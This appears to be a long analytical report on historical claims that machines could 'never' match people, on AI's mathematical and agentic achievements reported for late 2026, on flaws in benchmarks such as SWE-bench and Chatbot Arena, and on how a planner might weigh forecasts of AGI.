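In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled the brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A year later Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience, use words properly, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He noted that people rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which could do only one simple job.

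Mortimer Taube, an expert on indexing documents, wrote in 1960 that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He thought that playing a game involved a certain kind of experience, such as seeing at a glance that a line of squares is empty. He wasn't denying that a computer could choose good moves. By his standard, a machine that beat everyone would still not be playing, so Deep Blue didn't refute his argument. The argument has its own problems, though, since blind people play chess.

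The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, although he called this speculation. He thought such a program might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess.

Penrose claimed in 1989 that mathematical insight goes beyond computation. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In a 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example that an object resting on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explained this, so no model trained only on text would ever learn it, even a future "GPT-5000". Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a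 year.

| Who and when | Claim (exact words in quotation marks) | What happened | Years until refuted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson, 1949 | A machine must write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" to equal a brain | Machines write sonnets, but nobody can tell whether they feel anything | – | Untested |
| People Turing had in mind, 1950 | Machines will never learn from experience, use words properly, fall in love, etc. | A checkers program that learned beat a former state champion in the 1960s; love has no agreed test | Under 20 for learning | Partly refuted, partly too vague |
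| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | High-quality automatic translation will not arrive "in the foreseeable future" | Machine translation stayed poor for decades | – | Upheld |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | "No existing or imaginable program" will find the right meaning of "pen" | Language models find it easily | About 60 | Refuted |
| Taube, 1960 | Machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football" | Programs beat every human, but he meant the experience of playing | – | Too vague |
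| Bar-Hillel, 1962 | Automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators" | It comes close for much technical text | About 60 | Refuted |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | For digital computers, problems like chess are "amenable to only a small extent" | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | 32 | Refuted |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Everyday activity, including ordinary language, is "totally intractable" for digital computers | ChatGPT appeared in 2022 | 57 | Refuted for language |
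| Hofstadter, 1979 | A program that can beat anyone at chess will need general intelligence | Deep Blue could only play chess | 18 | Refuted |
| Penrose, 1989 | No computation can reproduce mathematical insight | AI proves major theorems, but people dispute whether that requires insight | – | Untested |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Machines cannot master dialogue "in its full generality" | ChatGPT appeared in 2022 | 3 | Refuted for ordinary conversation |
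| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A system trained only on form cannot learn meaning | Models do well on tests of comprehension, but people dispute whether that shows meaning | – | Untested |
| LeCun, 2022 | No text-only model will learn that an object moves with the table under it | Language models answer correctly | About 1 | Refuted |

Nearly all the refuted claims are about tasks that people could watch a machine attempt. The claims about feeling, insight and meaning are still open, mostly because nobody agrees on how to test them. The sceptics' predictions were much more accurate when they were limited to a period or a method. Bar-Hillel's prediction about the foreseeable future was correct, and Dreyfus was right that programs built from explicit rules would not cope with everyday life.

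None of the refuted claims was directly about general intelligence. A machine can pass every test in the table and still fall short of AGI, so the table cannot be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. It is better evidence about people's judgement, because several well-informed thinkers were sure that a particular task was beyond any computer, gave plausible reasons, and were wrong.

Hofstadter once expected human-like AI to take hundreds of years, according to Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). By 2023, he had seen computers translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry, all sooner than he had thought possible. He described feeling "a certain kind of terror of an oncoming tsunami".

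### Did the critics change the test?

AI researchers often complain that critics name a task, watch a machine do it, and then say it never required intelligence. The complaint is sometimes fair. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith treated conversation as the key test, but in 2026, when chatbots were widespread, they asked instead for tests that examiners constantly renew and keep out of the training data.

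Other critics had stated their conditions in advance. Before any computer had written a sonnet, Jefferson said that it had to come from real emotion. Dreyfus distinguished "zeroing in" on promising moves from "counting out" alternatives 32 years before Deep Blue won by counting out. He could consistently say that the machine had not done what human players do, although he had to admit that it played far better than he had expected.

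Chess was also a poor test from the start, and both the critics and the field's pioneers chose it. According to an account cited by Muehlhauser (2016), the pioneers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have found the core of human thought. Both sides overlooked evidence they already had that many brilliant people play chess badly and many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at other things.

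Even Kasparov misread one of Deep Blue's moves. Distillations reports that he thought a strange sacrifice in the first game showed either human interference or real creativity. One of the machine's engineers later explained that it was a glitch in which the program failed to settle on the best move and picked one at random.

We can judge a test of general intelligence by what else a machine that passes it can do. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was very weak evidence of general intelligence. The language models that learned to converse can also translate, write software and prove theorems, so conversation was a much better test. The failure of the 2019 claim should therefore worry a sceptic more than the failure of Hofstadter's. But conversation is still an imperfect test, because a model can talk fluently about plumbing without being able to fix a pipe.

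### Which predictions do people remember?

A list like the one above can exaggerate how often sceptics are wrong, because failed predictions make better stories. Suppose sceptics make 100 predictions and machines refute 20 of them. If writers repeat half of the refuted predictions but only one in twenty of the rest, readers will see ten refuted predictions and four others. Sceptics will then seem to have been wrong 71 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because nobody has collected a representative sample of "never" predictions about AI.

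The table's tally is also distorted because machines can refute a "never" claim, but waiting cannot confirm one. The ratio of refuted to upheld claims therefore doesn't give the chance that the next "never" will fail.

Researchers probably solve the tasks that sceptics name sooner than other, equally difficult tasks. When a respected critic says that no computer will ever do something specific, researchers have a good reason to try it.

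Retelling can also change what people said. Taube's remark about football and Dreyfus's about amateur chess both sound much bolder without their context. Armstrong and colleagues begin one section of their paper with an unsourced remark, supposedly by a Boeing engineer, that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the ten-seat Boeing 247. Optimistic predictions can be distorted too. Muehlhauser found that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, denied making one of the most quoted forecasts of human-level AI, which appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970.

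Forecasting contests avoid much of this problem, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters how well AI would do on two tests by June 2022. Grey and Segerie report that the forecasters expected a score of 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3 percent. The forecasters expected 57.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge, and the best score was 67.5 percent.

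The forecasters underestimated progress again the following year. Steinhardt's own predictions for 2023 were better. The mathematics result was slightly below the middle of his predicted range, and the other result was somewhat above it. These predictions were about dates, not permanent limits, and two tests are a small sample. Still, the results suggest that selective memory doesn't explain everything, since informed people underestimated AI even when nobody could pick the failures afterwards.

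### Impossible inventions outside AI

Experts have made the same kind of mistake about other technologies. In 1934 Albert Einstein told reporters that trying to get useful energy by bombarding atoms was like shooting birds in the dark where there are few birds. He was right about that method, because most of the particles miss. But other scientists then discovered that a uranium nucleus can split and release neutrons, which split more nuclei, and the first nuclear reactor started running in 1942. People who took Einstein's remark to mean that atomic energy was impossible were wrong.

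In 1957 Lee de Forest, a pioneer of radio, said that a crewed journey to the Moon and back would never happen "regardless of all future advances". Astronauts landed on the Moon 12 years later. He had based his prediction on the enormous difficulty of the project, not on any physical law.

Some impossibility claims have held up well. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or supposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including dividing any angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. The academy was right about all four. Mathematicians proved the geometry problems unsolvable in 1837 and 1882, and physicists established the law of conservation of energy in the 1840s. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, that law is in effect a prediction about every perpetual-motion machine anyone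 will ever build.

The academy reached its decision decades before anyone had the proofs, so a sceptic can be right about a permanent limit before being able to prove it. But the geometry result applies only to certain tools. With a marked ruler, anyone can divide an angle into three equal parts. The limit in Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy also depends on the method. He admitted that physicists eventually turned lead into gold by changing atomic nuclei rather than using chemistry.

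A prediction that something will never happen can also hold when no law of nature rules it out. In the late 1950s Ford designed a car to run on a small nuclear reactor. Anyone who said then that people would never drive such cars has been right so far, because the cars would be dangerous and expensive and nobody needs them. This example is weak support for the claim that AI will never reach human-level general intelligence, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to improve AI.

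To rule out human-level AI as firmly as physics rules out perpetual motion, someone would have to find a law that prevents any machine from having general intelligence but allows brains to have it. The laws that rule out perpetual motion apply to living things as well as machines, which is why animals need food.

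## What can AI do at the end of 2026, and what does it still fail at?

Between September and December 2026, AI systems produced proofs that settled three famous open problems in mathematics. AI agents also complete long software projects with little supervision. But they are much less dependable when their work can't be checked automatically, and robots still struggle with ordinary housework.

### Three famous problems

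On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time (a "blowup"). The question had been open for about 90 years, and the proof resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In the solution, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving. The fluid forms a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite.

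OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company used AI agents to find its proof. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. Staff gave that solution to other agents and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents then found the Navier–Stokes proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to rewrite it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

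On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a stronger result, produced with heavy use of AI. They proved that blowup can occur with no outside force. Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one.

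Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum converges when the real part of s is above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The function can also be written as a product over the prime numbers, so the places where it equals zero contain information about how the primes are spread out. Some of these zeros are at negative even numbers. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

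Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach, but that Claude supplied key steps he did not yet fully understand and, he wrote, "far outpaced me". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

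On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and operators, which move the points of such a space in a linear way. The question was whether every bounded operator maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace by joining operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces with very small links, according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026).

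"Closed" means that the subspace contains all its limit points. Without this condition, the answer is easily yes, because the combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form such a subspace for any nonzero point x. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) tested the proof by deleting the condition from the Lean code, and the proof failed, as it should. The unaltered version passed three separate proof checkers.

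People contributed to all these results. The September proof relied heavily on a technique by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved fluid motion to produce a blowup but needed a less smooth force. The invariant subspace proof grew out of an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker problem. Claude read the manuscript on 5 November and had the proof nine days later. These contributions make it harder to say how much the machines achieved alone. But human mathematicians also build on one another's work, so relying on earlier work is not a sign of a limit specific to machines.

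### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures AI agents by their *time horizon*. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests how often an AI agent succeeds at each one. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent will succeed at 94 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 50 percent of 16-hour tasks. An agent with a 16-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to complete two days' work.

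The best models had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. By February 2026, METR estimated the leading model's horizon at more than ten hours, but the margin of error was very wide because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes the measure less useful now that horizons are long enough to matter most to employers.

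Some much longer projects have succeeded. Anthropic reports that a team of agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. The agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s rather than discovering a new one, but they had to keep an enormous project consistent. Lean helped by rejecting any step that didn't follow. OpenAI's internal research tasks are less clear-cut, and in October agents still failed at more than half of those that would take a person two to four hours.

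### The ARC tests

The researcher François Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a familiar task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can train a system to do well on it with enough practice data. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, solved none of the puzzles.

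| Version | Released | Task | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | About 20% (best contest entry, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | Under 5% | 84.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | Under 1% | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

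The first version lasted five years, the second eleven months and the third less than six months. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and the model's highest score required thousands of dollars' worth of computing per puzzle. But the hidden puzzles were new to o3, and later systems did well on the harder versions too.

Chollet's ARC tests measure something that ordinary exams miss, and for years language models were very bad at them. The models' later success rules out the claim that they can only repeat solutions they have seen, but it doesn't establish general intelligence, because every ARC task is short and has a definite answer. Astra's score also fell to 62.7 percent when it had only its own written notes.

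### Why test scores can mislead

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 real software problems from public projects. An AI program solves one if its repair passes the project's own tests. AI developers regularly advertised their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting those scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* recounts that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

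The flawed tests lowered the models' scores, and memorised solutions raised them. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the test. If no correct repair could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score only 84 percent, and the best reported scores were already about 80 percent. Memorisation could even let a model pass a test that would reject a good original answer. Nobody can work out a model's true ability from its score without knowing the size of both effects.

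Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen in training. Leading models scored about 23 percent when it was released in 2025, compared with over 70 percent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. But SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also longer and harder by design, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

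Contamination means that test questions or their answers have got into the training data. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could fill it in correctly. That is difficult to explain unless the questions were in their training data. But a review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all circumstances.

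Developers can also distort rankings without cheating on any question. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the best of the ten will on average score about 15 points too high.

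These are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Sarma and colleagues note that top models often score close to the maximum on a leading benchmark within two years of the benchmark's release. They recommend that organisations outside the AI companies run tests with new questions every month and secret questions under strict control.

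### Do the proofs escape these objections?

The new mathematics avoids the main contamination worry, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. However, Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products in his own work on fluids before the September result, and OpenAI says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from this use helped to improve its models. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a different problem by then, so their work did not contain the proof OpenAI published.

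Goodhart's law matters little here either. Lean's checker only tests whether each step follows, whereas an AI judge may score a long, confident answer above a correct one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The remaining danger is that the code proves the wrong statement, which is why people compared the statements so carefully.

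A better objection is selection bias. If a company tries thousands of problems and announces only the ones it solves, the public doesn't see the failures. In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, and they solved one. But the Riemann hypothesis was famous long before anyone could have picked it to suit an AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

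Few people expected the proof so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that a panel of forecasters with good track records had put the chance of AI or humans solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10 percent.

The most important doubt, from the same article, is whether this ability extends much beyond mathematics and programming. In both fields, a model can practise on millions of problems and get a reliable verdict on each attempt. A machine might therefore solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be bad at tasks without such reliable feedback, such as planning a wedding.

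### Where AI still falls short

AI is still weak at work that nobody can check automatically, such as writing clear proofs. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it is clear, elegant or useful to another mathematician. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received from Alpöge in their work on fluids the "most horrendous I have ever read". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. One team has since reduced its 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026). Alpöge was in a hurry and deliberately let the proof grow long as a joke, so it may understate how well Claude can write.

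Most jobs are more like explaining a proof than checking one. Astra scores roughly 40 to 60 percent on office work, which is impressive for a machine, but an employee who failed half of their assignments would soon lose the job. Still, checking a draft takes much less time than writing one, so even an unreliable system can save a lot of work. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call language models "very effective and efficient" for software engineering if people review the output carefully.

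**Learning on the job.** A model's internal numbers normally stop changing when training ends. After that, it can learn from what happens during a task only by keeping a record that it can consult, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra scored much lower when it had only its own notes, which suggests that models lose a good deal when they have to summarise what they have learned. A human accountant, by contrast, gradually absorbs thousands of details about a client without writing most of them down. Nobody has yet shown whether longer memories and better notes are enough to close this gap or whether it will take a new way of training.

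**Physical work.** In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025, teams trained simulated robots to do 50 household chores, such as tidying a room or preparing food. The organisers provided 10,000 demonstrations, but the winning program earned only about 26 percent of the available credit, even though robots in simulation don't have to deal with broken parts, slippery floors or pets. That result is a year old, so it is a poor guide to the best robots today, but it shows how far robots lagged behind language models, which were already writing much of the world's new software.

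**Simple mistakes.** Brockman of OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that AI was "very jagged" and still struggled with some very basic tasks, R&D World reported. Gary Marcus gave examples in an October 2025 talk, including image generators that drew five hands when someone asked for three. He attributes such errors to a structural weakness that makes models do badly when a situation differs from their training. Individual examples are weak evidence for this because developers often fix them within months. The greater concern for users is that the mistakes are hard to predict from a model's other abilities, since a model that can prove a theorem, unlike a person who can, may still miscount hands.

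### What do the impossibility arguments rule out?

An argument for a permanent limit on AI is much more useful if it rules out something people could observe. The main arguments differ widely in how far they do this.

| Argument | What it rules out | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | A program that can prove everything human mathematicians can | No observation could settle it |
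| Van Rooij and colleagues | A trained program that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance | Yes, in ordinary conversation |
| Landgrebe and Smith | A machine that can handle sequences of words or symbols absent from its training data | Yes |
| Landgrebe and Smith | A machine that stays reliable while conditions keep changing | Not over long periods |
| Denning | A machine with common sense, social understanding and performance skills | In part |

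The Riemann proof does not refute Penrose. A Lean proof is a derivation in a formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from finding any proof that exists in such a system. In principle, a simple program could find the proof by trying every possible text in order of length, but that would take far longer than the age of the universe. Claude's achievement was to find a proof in a reasonable time, and Gödel's theorem does not concern how long a search takes. People who cited Penrose to predict that machines would be poor mathematicians were wrong, but their prediction never followed from the theorem.

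Landgrebe and Smith say their prediction about new sequences is "already obvious" from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Apple researchers tested AI models on puzzles. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take at least 32,767. The models' accuracy collapsed as the stacks grew, but critics pointed out that the models had to write out every move and could run out of room. The puzzle is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so the failures are stronger evidence that models struggle with long answers than that they struggle with unfamiliar ones.

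Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about changing conditions is more serious, and the new proofs don't test it, because the rules of mathematics stay the same. They also argue that machines can never acquire practical intelligence, the mostly unconscious know-how behind everyday action, because nobody could supply suitable training data. But a robot can generate its own data by practising, and one learned to play decent table tennis this way. Household robots will be a much better test of the claim about practical intelligence, and of Denning's claim.

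The weaknesses of current AI are not good evidence for a permanent limit either. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that such a limit exists, write that it would be "a mistake to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates our impossibility thesis". Their thesis covers every possible machine, while a flawed benchmark shows only that one test can't establish what a few existing machines can do. They also accept that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though more modestly.

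They could make the disagreement easier to settle by naming in advance a job that AI will not be able to do, such as running a small shop for three years, through changes in suppliers, prices and regulations, with no more help than a human manager gets. If an AI succeeded, they would have to explain why the shop was not a complex system. If several well-funded attempts failed for the same reason, even after developers had tried different kinds of AI, that would be stronger evidence for their argument than any benchmark score.

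## What probability should a planner give to "never"?

People have often predicted human-level AI too early. These failed predictions are the sceptics' best historical evidence, so a planner has to decide how much they should raise the probability of "never" and how to weigh them against what experts expect now.

### Missed deadlines

In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Two years later the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems in science would arrive in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. By 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

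Muehlhauser read many of these forecasts in their original context and found that some were milder than their reputation. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and in jobs that involve face-to-face contact. Minsky denied making the boldest forecast, which appeared in *Life* magazine. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, said in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range that hasn't been proved wrong but is too wide to be much use.

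Researchers as a group were more cautious than their most famous members. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists answered a survey about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said it would take longer. The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half were too optimistic. The other 42 percent were right, but they had predicted a long wait rather than "never".

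### Always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined the record more systematically, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50 percent chance.

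The predictions differed widely, often by fifty years. Forecasters most often put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as they did in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. The fifteen forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient because it makes the forecaster's work sound important and nobody can check it for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala call the pattern weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

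The paper is best known for concluding that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's. That conclusion comes from a spreadsheet mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public data didn't record who was an expert. The column they relied on recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster had relied on expert intuition and given no further reasons. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong later sorted the predictions by the forecasters' field:

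| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So forecasts did differ by field. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, either because they knew more or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The groups are small, and the sample is lopsided. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in the collection came from AI's founders, one circle of 1990s futurists and one interviewer's subjects.

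Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why such forecasts are poor has held up better. Experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but people who forecast AGI may wait decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that takes only hard work and money, which managers can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it 14 years later, in November 2026.

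Confident sceptics get even less feedback than people who predict human-level AI in twenty years, because "never" has no date on which to check it. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that everyone should be much less certain about any date. A planner who follows their advice and widens a twenty-year forecast will move some probability to later dates and to "never", but also some to earlier dates.

### Seventy years without success

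The failure to build AGI so far is still some evidence that it will never be built. If people had been trying for ten thousand years, "never" would look much more plausible. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how much weight this failure should get. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and that nobody had built AGI.

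The simplest answer uses a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If N attempts have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(N + 2). Treat each year as an attempt. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of another 16 failures in a row is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80 percent

That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that by the same rule, the scientists at Dartmouth should have expected a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten years, though few inventions come that quickly.

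Davidson therefore starts with a much smaller chance, 1/X, for the first year. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(X + n). Based on how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken, he judged that X was probably between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value. He also tried counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years, which made AGI look more likely because both were growing fast. Overall, he gave AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

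He also allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose that in 1956 you thought there was a 20 percent chance of this, and that X is 300. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 years without success is 299/363, or 82 percent. If it is impossible, the chance is 100 percent. Your probability that AGI is impossible should now be

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) ≈ 23 percent

So 64 years of failure raise the probability only from 20 to 23 percent, and six more years would raise it to 24. The failures are weak evidence that AGI is impossible, because a possible but very difficult invention would probably have taken this long too. They are strong evidence only for someone who expected early success, such as a person who believed Simon in 1960. If X is 10, for example, the same failures raise the probability from 20 to 67 percent.

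On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the method "useless", because there was no clear "first trial" and no reason to think its chance of success is related to that of later trials. Davidson replies that the method only needs a reasonable spread of guesses about how much total effort AGI will take, whether or not AI research is really a series of separate trials. But he agrees that the result depends heavily on X, and that choosing X is very subjective.

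The method also ignores everything researchers have achieved, such as machines that now prove famous theorems. Davidson intended his estimate as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence. The initial probability that AGI is impossible is also just an assumption. If you start at 5 percent instead of 20, you end at 6. A planner can therefore use the calculation to work out how much past failures should raise that probability, but needs another basis for choosing the initial value.

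### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal responded. Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines better and cheaper than people at every task, would be feasible if science continued "without major negative disruption". On average, they gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. They gave the full automation of labour a 50 percent chance by 2116.

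Earlier surveys gave later dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the survey behind the 2016 figure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) supplies the 2019 figure, which is for machines that can do every or almost every human task.

| Year of survey | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

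The forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If researchers habitually chose a date a fixed number of years away, it would have moved a year later every year. The pattern looks more like a reaction to evidence than a habit, although people can also overreact to impressive news.

The exact dates deserve little trust. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The 50 percent point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted replied. Respondents also thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three. The survey's test allowed no human help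 after the first instruction, so someone could argue that OpenAI's staff did too much for the result to count, but the implied date of 2050 now looks far too late. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is also too late, because HLMI requires physical skills too, such as wiring a new house, which respondents put 17 years away.

Other forecasts have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, and that forecasts on the website Metaculus have gone from about 50 years away to about five. They regard the agreement between different methods as a stronger signal than any one method. But the methods aren't fully independent, since the forecasters all follow the same news. Sarma and colleagues also note that there is no record of past AGI forecasts coming true or failing that could be used to calibrate new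 ones. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same experts repeatedly, should eventually help by showing who predicts nearer events well.

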